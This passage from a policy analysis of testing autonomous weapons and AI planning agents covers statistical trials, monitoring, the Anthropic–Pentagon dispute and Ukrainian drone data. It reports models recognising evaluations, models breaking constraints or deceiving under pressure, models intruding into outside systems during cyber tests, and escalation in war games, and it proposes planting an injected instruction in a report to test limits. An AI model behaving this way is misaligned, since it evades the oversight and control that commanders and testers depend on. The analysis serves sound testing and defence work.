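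The most useful proposal is a rule that separate software enforces before the agent's action takes effect. The software could reject any search area outside the authorised zone, or any recommendation based on a report more than 30 minutes old. Testers can check such a rule thoroughly because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But it can't establish whether the report was true, and nobody can yet turn an instruction such as "avoid unnecessary risk to farmers" into such a rule.

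Finally, testers should measure how much the agent's recommendations vary when nothing has changed. Suppose it recommends the same area in 85 of 100 identical runs. A later drop to 80 may be chance, but a drop to 50 would mean something has changed. The team can then replay recorded runs with parts of the memory removed to find out what. Richard and colleagues would also give the evidence an expiry date and a named owner. They don't specify how large a change should require new tests, so each programme would have to set its own threshold.

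### Updates, and tests that a model can recognise

When a headquarters uses a model hosted on a supplier's servers, the supplier can change it overnight. The new version may perform better on average but handle ambiguous reports worse. The contract should therefore fix the version, require notice of any update and let the programme keep the old version until the new one has passed the same tests. Official guidance may not prompt a programme to ask for these terms. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway has weak or no instructions on tracing models, deciding when to retrain them and managing declines in performance.

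Even a model version that is never updated may behave differently in a test than in use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, against a human baseline of 92 per cent. Those models are now old, and the result doesn't show that a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, but testers have to allow for the possibility.

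Suppose the planning agent makes a serious error in 1 per cent of the cases it recognises as tests and 5 per cent of those it doesn't. If it recognises four-fifths of the trial cases, the measured error rate will be 1.8 per cent, but the rate in war will be 5 per cent. More trials of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 1.8 per cent without moving the estimate closer to 5. Testers can reduce this risk by feeding the agent live reports during shadow operation, when no one acts on its recommendations, and comparing the results with those from staged exercises. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the exercise results.

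### What capability scores leave out

Suppliers like to quote benchmark scores, which have risen quickly. One of the best-known measures is the *time horizon* calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50 per cent of the time. METR also publishes horizons for an 80 per cent success rate. By comparison, the munition must handle non-targets correctly at least 99.75 per cent of the time, because its limit on false engagements is 0.25 per cent.

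A rough calculation shows how large the gap is. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer:

odds of success = (H / t)^k

Here H is the 50 per cent horizon, t is the length of the task and k sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's 50 per cent horizon is 16 hours and its 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of that, roughly the ratio METR has found for several models. At 80 per cent the odds are 4 to 1, so 5^k = 4 and k is about 0.86. A success rate of 99.75 per cent means odds of 399 to 1, which the curve reaches only for tasks about 1,050 times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, or about 55 seconds long.

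The 55-second figure is unreliable because METR's tasks were not designed to measure such rare failures, and a few badly written tasks could change it completely. But a 16-hour horizon clearly doesn't mean that a model can do 16 hours of staff work reliably.

The tasks also differ from weapons decisions in that most involve software, with a clear right answer and no enemy planting false information. Failing one usually means not finishing it, which harms nobody. How often a model fails these tasks doesn't show how often it would recommend a harmful strike, such as one on a tractor. A high score is a reason to think a model is worth testing for a military task, but it can't replace the test.

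### Staying within authorised scope

An agent can also exceed its authority while doing its job well. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Richard and colleagues see the disclosures as a sign that evaluating these models is still an open problem, even for their developers.

The review also covers benchmark tests in which many leading models, when pressured to achieve a result, broke their constraints or acted deceptively over several steps. Newer models were not reliably safer. These results are a reason not to assume that a more capable model will be more obedient, though they don't give an error rate for military planning.

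The planning agent might exceed its scope by diverting a drone that another unit needs, or by sending coordinates straight to the munition's crew as if the commander had approved them. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent exercises whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander has granted it. The simplest remedy is to take the tools away. If the agent can read reports but can't write to the crew's display, it can't send coordinates there, however it interprets its orders.

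Testers should then attack those limits. They could plant a message in a reconnaissance report telling the agent to ignore its search boundary, since language models can mistake text they read for an instruction. They should count how often the agent tries to cross the boundary as well as how often it succeeds. If separate software blocks all 40 attempts in a trial, the limit has worked, but the attempts would still be a good reason to choose a different model.

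### Models in crisis war games

Several studies have let models play national leaders, which tests their judgment more directly than a software task does. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been more careful.

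*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and language models simulating teams of those experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The responses were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

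Newer models still escalate in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models used at least one tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and none chose to give in, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

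The 95 per cent figure describes Payne's games and doesn't estimate how often a model advising a real government would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne designed the games as nuclear crises and offered nuclear options throughout, and the models may have played them as fiction. The sample was also small, at 21 games between three models, and newer models have since replaced those three. The Coons-Reed bill would in any case keep the decision on a nuclear strike away from AI.

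The effect of the deadline is more useful to testers, because anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have judged it cautious. The planning agent's testers could use the same method by writing pairs of scenarios that differ in one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the enemy's country. If the agent recommends a strike in one and waiting in the other, the testers have found a fault without having to decide which answer was right.

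### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The reliability of general-purpose models became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes documents from both sides. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

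Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon in January that the company had based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions but said that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The company's objection to surveillance relied more on gaps in the law. It also argued that giving up its limits on these uses would contradict its values.

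In a memorandum of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. At a meeting on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later made a similar argument in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, writing that military authority does not belong to "a tech company".

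Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to an April order from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

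The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the courts reached different results. In August the California court found one designation to be unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and added that the department remained free to choose another supplier. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute defines a supply chain risk more broadly and, on the majority's reading, requires no hostile intent.

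The appeals court accepted the department's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would break its terms. Both items are open to dispute. The California court found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and Amodei said in his statement that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

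The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, which is another reason to specify a fixed model version in the contract.

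On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The court seems not to have ruled on the request by the end of November, so the exclusion from defence contracts remained in force.

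On 20 November Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. These exclusions are broader than the two restrictions the California court described, so he may have been referring to other terms or interpreting those two broadly.

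### What a test could have settled

Amodei's claim about reliability could be tested only once someone made it specific. "Lethal autonomous warfare" isn't one of the directive's classes. It would presumably cover the munition without its link, but might not cover the gun when it shoots at uncrewed drones. A fair trial would have put one fixed release of Claude in one weapon, with a stated task and error limit. A limit of 0.25 per cent would have required about 1,200 independent non-targets and no false selections, in conditions the model could not easily recognise as a test. Neither side appears to have published such a trial.

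A trial of Claude in one weapon could have supported or refuted Anthropic's claim for that weapon, but no trial could show that Claude was reliable for every lawful use. The Pentagon can fairly reply that a contract term only permits a use, and that its own directive still requires tests before it fields any autonomous weapon. Anthropic could answer that once it had given permission, it would have no say in whether those tests were good enough.

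The department's fear of refusals was also testable. If the government version of Claude completed 3,000 varied, authorised tasks without a refusal, its refusal rate would be below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The same test should apply to rival models, since a refusal during an operation is just as dangerous whichever company built the model.

The rest of the dispute was about who decides. If Claude had failed testing, Hegseth could still have insisted that the military, not a supplier, should judge what the failure meant. Anthropic could no longer have cited unreliability if Claude had passed, but it could still have refused on principle. It is up to contracts, courts and Congress to settle whether a company may restrict lawful uses of its product and whether the government may punish it for doing so.

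The department can buy from suppliers who accept its terms, but their acceptance isn't evidence that their models work. A company that has raised no concerns may have a better model, or may have tested it less. Before any general-purpose model helps to choose targets, its supplier should have to disclose the failures it knows about, and the department's testers should check those failures regardless of what the contract permits.

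## Limited fielding, monitoring and withdrawal

Even a weapon that has passed every trial will meet objects, weather and enemy tricks that the trials did not include. In the last four of the seven stages, from shadow operation to a wider operating envelope, a force therefore uses the weapon within limits and keeps collecting evidence, which may justify giving the weapon more authority or less.

### What shadow operation records

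During shadow operation, the gun tracks everything near the air base with its firing circuit disconnected. For each track, the log should hold the radar and camera data, the release and threshold in use, the model's score, and the time at which the gun would have fired, if any. Engineers should keep the rejected tracks even when storage is short, because without them nobody can calculate the false-engagement rate or find the drones that the gun missed.

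Meanwhile, an operator should select targets on a separate display that does not show the gun's selections. The log will then contain both human and machine decisions about the same tracks. Armed forces have no such comparison for combat.

The record becomes less realistic as a raid goes on. If ten drones attack and the gun "fires" at the first, that drone keeps flying, no wreckage appears on the radar, and no recoil shakes the camera. The first selection in each raid is therefore better evidence than the later ones. The munition's stand-in, a reusable drone with the same camera and computer, has a similar problem because it keeps flying after a selection that would have destroyed a real munition. Every vehicle it examines can count towards the error rates, but analysts should use only the first selection on each flight to estimate how many munitions would have hit a non-target.

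### When nobody knows what the object was

Air traffic records will identify most of the large aircraft that the gun tracks, but vehicles on a battlefield are harder to identify. Suppose the camera drone examines 2,000 vehicles besides the confirmed tanks. Analysts establish that 1,700 of them are non-targets but can't identify the other 300. The classifier selects two of the 1,700 and 12 of the 300 as targets.

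If the analysts leave out the unidentified vehicles, the false-engagement rate is 0.12 per cent, well below the munition's limit of 0.25 per cent. If they count all 300 as non-targets, the rate is 14 in 2,000, or 0.7 per cent. Testers should report both figures. The first is probably too low, because vehicles that analysts can't identify tend to be distant or half hidden, and classifiers also have trouble with such vehicles.

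The easiest way to narrow the range is to send a patrol or a second aircraft to identify the 12 selected vehicles. If ten were tanks and two were tractors, the rate would be between 0.20 and 0.24 per cent, whatever the other 288 turned out to be. Four errors among so few vehicles would still not give 95 per cent confidence. Testers should also check a random sample of the 288, since some may be tanks that the classifier missed.

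Analysts should label the pictures without seeing the classifier's scores, because automation bias can affect them as much as it affects operators. If two analysts disagree and no better source exists, the right label is "unknown".

### Limits on place, time and target

The first approval for automatic fire should be narrow. For the gun, it might look like this:

| Limit | First approval | Who may widen it |
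|---|---|---|
| Place | Three surveyed sectors away from the approach path | The officials who gave the approval, after shadow operation in the new sector |
| Time | 30 minutes at a time, during a raid | The base commander may renew it while the raid lasts, but only those officials may lengthen it |
| Target class | Uncrewed aircraft of the sizes used in trials | The same officials, after new trials and a legal review |
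| Number | 20 engagements before the gun stops and waits | The base commander, after someone has checked the log |

Any operator should be able to narrow these limits immediately, without asking. Only the officials should widen them, because the person who wants a wider limit is often under attack and has little time to consider what the evidence covers. The officials should widen one limit at a time. If the base adds a new sector and a new kind of target in the same week and errors rise, nobody will know which change caused the increase.

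An order can also expand authority without new test results. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed guidance that removed limits tying defensive action to the boundaries of American bases, as Smith (2026) reports in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*. The change makes sense as a legal rule, since a drone can film a base from outside the fence, but it is not evidence that a particular weapon is safe to use over the wider area.

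Mistakes can happen when a weapon passes to a new user. In February 2026, border officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, used a laser borrowed from the Pentagon to shoot down what they took for drug cartel drones. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that they had hit metallic party balloons, and that aviation officials then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. People made this mistake, and the account does not attribute it to a learned model. But when a base lends a weapon to another agency, the crew, the training and probably the procedures change, so the earlier crew trials no longer apply.

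### Changes that cancel earlier evidence

After fielding, the log should include everything recorded during shadow operation, plus the authority in force at the time, each proposal the operator approved or rejected, every press of the stop control, and what investigators later found at the target. It should also identify the sensor, because a replacement lens can matter as much as new software.

| Change | Example | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that may survive |
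|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A retrained classifier | Error rates and crew trials | Warhead tests, and boundary tests if that code is unchanged |
| Sensor | A camera with a new lens | Error rates on recorded images and in flight | Warhead tests |
| Terrain | Irrigated farmland instead of desert | False-engagement rate, and the lowest safe density of targets | Tests of the stop control |
| Target set | Towed guns added to tanks | Detection rate, false-engagement rate and legal review | Boundary and time-limit tests |
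| Enemy tactics | Timber cages on tanks | Detection rate and red-team results | Tests of parts that the new tactic does not affect |
| Users | Another agency borrows the weapon | Crew trials | Tests of the model alone |

A programme controls most of these changes and can schedule the new tests. The enemy can change tactics without warning, so someone has to look for new tactics in the log, captured equipment and reports from the front.

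Small changes can also add up. If ten successive releases each raise the false-engagement rate by a tenth, each may pass as an insignificant update, but the last will have 2.6 times the original rate. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* asks testers to decide when changes have in effect produced a new weapon. They can do this only if they compare each release with the one officials approved, not just with the previous one.

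The Coons-Reed bill in the U.S. Senate would write triggers for retesting into law. It would require new tests for each new or revised "operating state", and tests of the whole system when a change to its "state transition matrix", which lists the system's modes and what switches it between them, makes them necessary. These triggers suit a change like the gun's switch from operator selection to automatic fire. They work less well for retraining, because a retrained classifier may have the same modes and still mistake more tractors for tanks. A separate clause covers "any further changes", but its stated aim is to keep critical safety features from degrading, and the bill does not specify whether accurate recognition is one of them.

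### A rule for suspending the munition

Suppose the munition has entered service and the log covers 400 non-targets that it examined. Where five objects in 100 are true targets, a munition examines about 20 non-targets for each strike, so this is the record of roughly 20 munitions. At the permitted rate of 0.25 per cent, one false engagement is expected. The force has to decide beforehand how many would make it suspend the weapon:

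| False engagements that trigger suspension | Chance of suspending if the true rate is 0.25% | Chance of suspending if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 91% |
| 3 | 8% | 76% |
| 4 | 2% | 57% |

With a trigger of four, the force would rarely suspend a munition that meets its limit, but about 43 per cent of the time it would keep using one whose error rate had quadrupled. A trigger of three would detect the rise more often, but over ten batches of 400 the force would have a 57 per cent chance of suspending a sound munition at least once, compared with 17 per cent for a trigger of four.

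Data on 1,600 non-targets, with a trigger of nine, would keep the chance of a false alarm at 2 per cent and raise the chance of detecting a true rate of 1 per cent to 98 per cent. However, the force would suspend the munition only after it had struck nine non-targets, some of them with people inside. Field data therefore can't replace the trials before fielding, in which a wrong selection harms nobody.

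As in trials, some events should stop the weapon the first time they happen, such as the gun selecting a crewed aircraft, the munition leaving its search area, or a stop control failing.

Near misses, in which a non-target scores just below the firing threshold, can give an earlier warning than errors. Suppose 2 per cent of non-targets normally produce near misses, and a new kind of netting on farm machinery raises this to 5 per cent. An alarm set at 15 near misses in 400 non-targets would go off by chance about 2 per cent of the time, and would detect the change about 90 per cent of the time. A near miss harms nobody, so this alarm should lead to new tests, and to suspension only if they go badly. If a munition is without its link, its scores are lost when it explodes, so its owner should keep flying the camera drone over similar ground for as long as the munition is in service.

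A suspension also has to take effect on weapons already issued. A force may have spread 5,000 munitions among dozens of units, some of them out of contact. One solution is to build the autonomous mode so that it switches off after a set date unless the unit loads a new code. Commanders will fairly object that a code might expire during a battle, but the munition could still work with an operator's approval where the communications link holds. After a suspension, only new test results should restore the authority to use the autonomous mode, because a month without incidents proves nothing if the mode was switched off.

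### Errors that nobody reports

The suspension rule depends on the force learning of every false engagement. If investigators discover only half of them, a munition with a true rate of 1 per cent will have a recorded rate of 0.5 per cent, and the chance of reaching four recorded errors falls from 57 to 14 per cent. If they discover a quarter, its recorded rate will match that of a munition that meets the limit. Khan and Gopal investigated air strikes in Iraq and found far more that killed civilians than the coalition had acknowledged, which suggests that investigators may discover fewer than a quarter of false engagements.

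A munition without its link is especially prone to this problem because it may strike unseen, deep in enemy territory. According to CSIS's paper on autonomy, the president's June memorandum on AI requires *controllability*, which CSIS describes as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. It is hard to see how an owner could meet that requirement for strikes that nobody observes.

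The force should record an uninspected strike as "unknown", never as a success. It should also choose a random sample of strikes, perhaps one in five, and send an aircraft to photograph each site. The sample should be random because units will prefer to photograph visible successes, such as burning tanks. Reports from residents and aid groups should go into the same log, even when the unit that fired disputes them.

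### The cost of waiting

Delay can also kill people. The DoD Inspector General (2026) visited ten American installations and activities where drone incursions had occurred. In Ukraine, faster Russian drones can cut the time mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). In six seconds, an operator who needs four seconds to approve each target could approve only one.

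A rough calculation can show when to let the gun select targets. Suppose the base faces two raids a month, and in each raid one more drone gets through when operators select the targets than when the gun does. If one in 20 of these extra drones kills someone, each month of delay results in 0.1 more deaths on average.

Fielding the gun also puts friendly aircraft at risk. After 3,000 approaches in shadow operation in which the gun selected no friendly aircraft as a target, the true selection rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent. If the automatic mode runs only during raids, and one friendly aircraft strays into the area in every tenth raid, an average of 0.2 friendly aircraft a month are exposed to it. With 50 people aboard each and every selection fatal, the expected loss is at most 0.01 lives a month, a tenth of the expected loss from delay. If the mode ran all the time, 500 aircraft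 a month would be exposed, and the same pessimistic rate would imply 25 deaths a month.

On these invented figures, the base should switch on the automatic mode during raids without waiting for perfect evidence, and keep it off at other times. These restrictions make the early approval defensible, so approval without them needs much stronger evidence. Delaying the munition's autonomous mode usually does less harm, because the commander can still use the munition with an operator's approval while trials continue.

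### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). If an authority doesn't answer a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. According to ExecutiveGov, the memorandum's interim approvals let crews use a system while the longer paperwork continues, and officials must reuse earlier clearances from any service, command or federal agency.

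A corrected version followed, dated 5 November. Vincent reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defence against small drones. The correction removed references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned programmes, along with a line about that official helping to coordinate a fielding review, and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The reported changes do not affect the rules on interim approvals and shared tests.

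There is a good case for the memorandum, because officials who refuse a weapon rarely get the blame for a drone that gets through, and recording the consequences of refusal corrects for this. The memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and counts delivery as a success only if crews can use the system lawfully and safely. Its press release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, adds that existing rules on operational use still apply and that the memorandum does not authorise any compromise to public safety.

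Bases could also gather evidence faster by sharing tests. Showing that the gun selects fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000 takes 30,000 approaches, which is five years of traffic at a base with 6,000 approaches a year. Ten similar bases running the same release could collect that many in six months. The shared record belongs with the task force, which the memorandum makes a repository for technical data and common hazard assessments.

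But shared results can hide a high rate of false selections at one base. Suppose nine of the ten bases record no false selections in a year, while the tenth, beside a gliding club, records two. The combined rate is one in 30,000, but the rate at the tenth base is one in 3,000. A base that reuses another's tests should therefore run its own shadow operation to cover the differences in traffic, terrain and sensors.

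Temporary approvals may also become permanent. Once crews depend on the gun, letting its interim approval expire amounts to denying a request, and the official responsible may have to record a risk of inaction. Renewing the approval takes less effort, even if nobody has run the missing tests. Each interim approval should therefore state which evidence is missing, who will collect it and when the approval ends. Officials should renew it only if that work has progressed. The task force should record approvals that went wrong as well as delays.

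Outside scrutiny of counter-drone systems has narrowed. In April 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of how far the services had followed the task force's guidance on testing, acquiring and using these systems. In June the office changed the objective to whether the systems work together, and renamed the project *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (DoD Inspector General, 2026). The new evaluation is useful, but it does not show whether the systems were tested properly.

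### What the fighting in Ukraine shows

Ukraine has more experience of these weapons than any test range could provide. The most encouraging figures are for *terminal guidance*, in which software steers a drone over the last stretch to its target. Kateryna Bondar reported in a CSIS paper of March 2025 that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets around 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones that pilots fly by hand. An improvement of that size is plausible where jamming cuts the pilot's link just before impact. However, nobody assigned the two kinds of drone at random, so better crews may have received the better equipment. The pilot also usually chooses the target, so the figures support letting software finish an attack but provide almost no evidence about letting it choose what to attack.

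Interceptor drones chase other drones and ram them or explode beside them. They account for a third of the aerial targets that Ukraine destroys, according to its air force, cited in *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (Military Times, 2026). The commander-in-chief said that in February 2026 they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or about one for every four sorties. President Zelensky had earlier claimed an average success rate of over 60 per cent. Both figures could be true if he counted only the flights that reached a target, but a buyer who planned on 60 per cent per launch might order less than half the interceptors needed.

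We can learn little about AI from most of those interceptions. A commander in Lazar's Group, one of the most effective interceptor units, told Military Times that his pilots fly mostly by hand because the AI features "sometimes" don't work. He wanted better radar more than better software.

Newer systems automate more of the work. SkyFall trained the software for its P1-Sun Long interceptor on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions, according to a New York Times report summarised by UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. In a demonstration for journalists, the software found a decoy long before the pilot did. The pilot only confirms the attack, and the drone then steers itself. Ukraine's defence minister said that a company in a government programme had automated 95 per cent of the interception process. That figure measures how much of the work the software does, not how often the interceptions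 succeed.

The invented gun has real counterparts too. More than a dozen gun turrets that use AI and computer vision stand near Kyiv, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). In the article, an air force reserve officer explains how the turrets destroy jet-powered drones on their final approach, but this explanation does not show how often they succeed.

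Claimed kill rates for Russian jet drones depend heavily on the period chosen. Zoria (2026) reports 55 per cent in *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. The General Staff put the three-month average at nearly 60 per cent, with 80 per cent in some attacks, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. The air force then announced a record 84 per cent, which included drones it had jammed, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). All these figures cover every kind of defence, including fighter aircraft.

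Decoys also make interception rates harder to interpret. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that Ukraine's overall rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December to 90 per cent in March. About a third of the aircraft in Russia's mass attacks are decoys. If the 90 per cent figure includes decoys and the defenders stopped all of them, they stopped only about 85 per cent of the armed drones.

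Governments at war and companies that want orders both have reasons to report success. Two crews may each claim to have downed the same drone, and wreckage often falls where nobody can check it. Even so, the trend towards cheap interceptors is probably real, because Ukraine keeps buying them with money it badly needs for other things.

None of these reports gives a false-engagement rate. Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners in 2022, so its crews rarely have to distinguish them from drones. Operators at an American base with a busy runway could learn a good deal from Ukraine about fast drones, decoys and jamming, but they would have to collect their own evidence about friendly aircraft.

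### Incident records and wartime waivers

The Senate proposals would make some monitoring compulsory. Before fielding, the Coons-Reed bill would require a regime to identify changes in a weapon's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail. After fielding, the service that owns the weapon would have to watch for changes that require new tests. These duties are useful, but the exception that appears to free the gun's automatic mode from the bill's testing duties would free it from these too, even though monitoring would yield the most data from this weapon.

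The U.S. Senate text does not explicitly require incidents to be recorded. The committee's version is better on this point because, according to the Arms Control Association, it includes a central repository for failures and near misses. The repository will work only if units report honestly, and they will report less if every entry leads to punishment. Aviation authorities have long protected people who report their own honest mistakes for this reason. The repository should also record how many objects each weapon examined, because three errors in 300 examinations is a much higher error rate than three in 30,000.

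Good records would also help put into practice a provision from Senator Mark Kelly that would ensure people keep authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Investigators can establish who was responsible for a bad strike only if the log records who set the search area, who approved the release and what each of them knew.

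The Coons-Reed bill's waiver is more worrying. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering could "temporarily waive" the updated pre-fielding legal review "for longer than one year" if the weapon is going to a real conflict or serves a compelling national interest. The intended wording may have been *no* longer than one year, but as written, the clause sets no upper limit. Since each verification lasts three years, the weapon could spend most of that time in combat before lawyers examined the fielded version.

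Some flexibility is reasonable in war, when a new release might save lives within days. But war is also when the munition will be used near civilians, and the Pentagon already expects lawyers to review counter-drone weapons in about ten days. A 30-day waiver, with notice to Congress and a review of the first strikes, would be enough for most emergencies. The General Counsel should also have to agree to the waiver, because the Under Secretary's main job is to develop new technology.

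### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new command under a four-star officer to expand the use of autonomous weapons across the armed forces. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports him as saying that realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat" would test these systems and show which to expand. Project Agincourt, a one-year effort, is preparing the command.

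The timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command is short. The project's leaders plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, they write, the Secretary can delegate his existing authorities. The president can create such a command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and buying powers Hegseth described may need a new law, according to National Law Review. The Senate committee's bill, which passed 18 to 9, would authorise a command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The Army has also ordered faster fielding of several systems by fiscal year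 2028, including "autonomous fires".

Supporters can point to Ukraine, where the head of the country's drone forces says that new technology sometimes surpasses a drone before its purchase is complete (quoted in Ryan, 2026, *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*). A two-year test programme would be useless for such a weapon. Bringing engineers and soldiers together could also improve testing, because engineers would learn within days of faults found at the front and could correct them.

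The project's leaders promise that "evidence will decide outcomes", in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. A competition can also favor the wrong weapon if its scoring is poorly chosen.

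Suppose two munitions search the same kind of area, with five tanks among every 100 objects, and each has enough fuel to examine 20 objects. The first meets the limits used here, with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-engagement rate of 0.25 per cent. The second has a lower firing threshold, which gives it rates of 97 and 2 per cent. The force launches 100 of each:

| | Strikes | Tanks hit | Non-targets hit |
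|---|---|---|---|
| First munition | 62 | 59 | 3 |
| Second munition | 75 | 54 | 21 |

A unit that counts only explosions will report that the second munition is better, by 75 explosions to 62. The second munition hits fewer tanks and seven times as many non-targets, but nobody at headquarters would know this without a data link or inspections of the sites. Before the new command uses combat results to decide which munitions to expand, people outside the firing units need to find out what each one hit.
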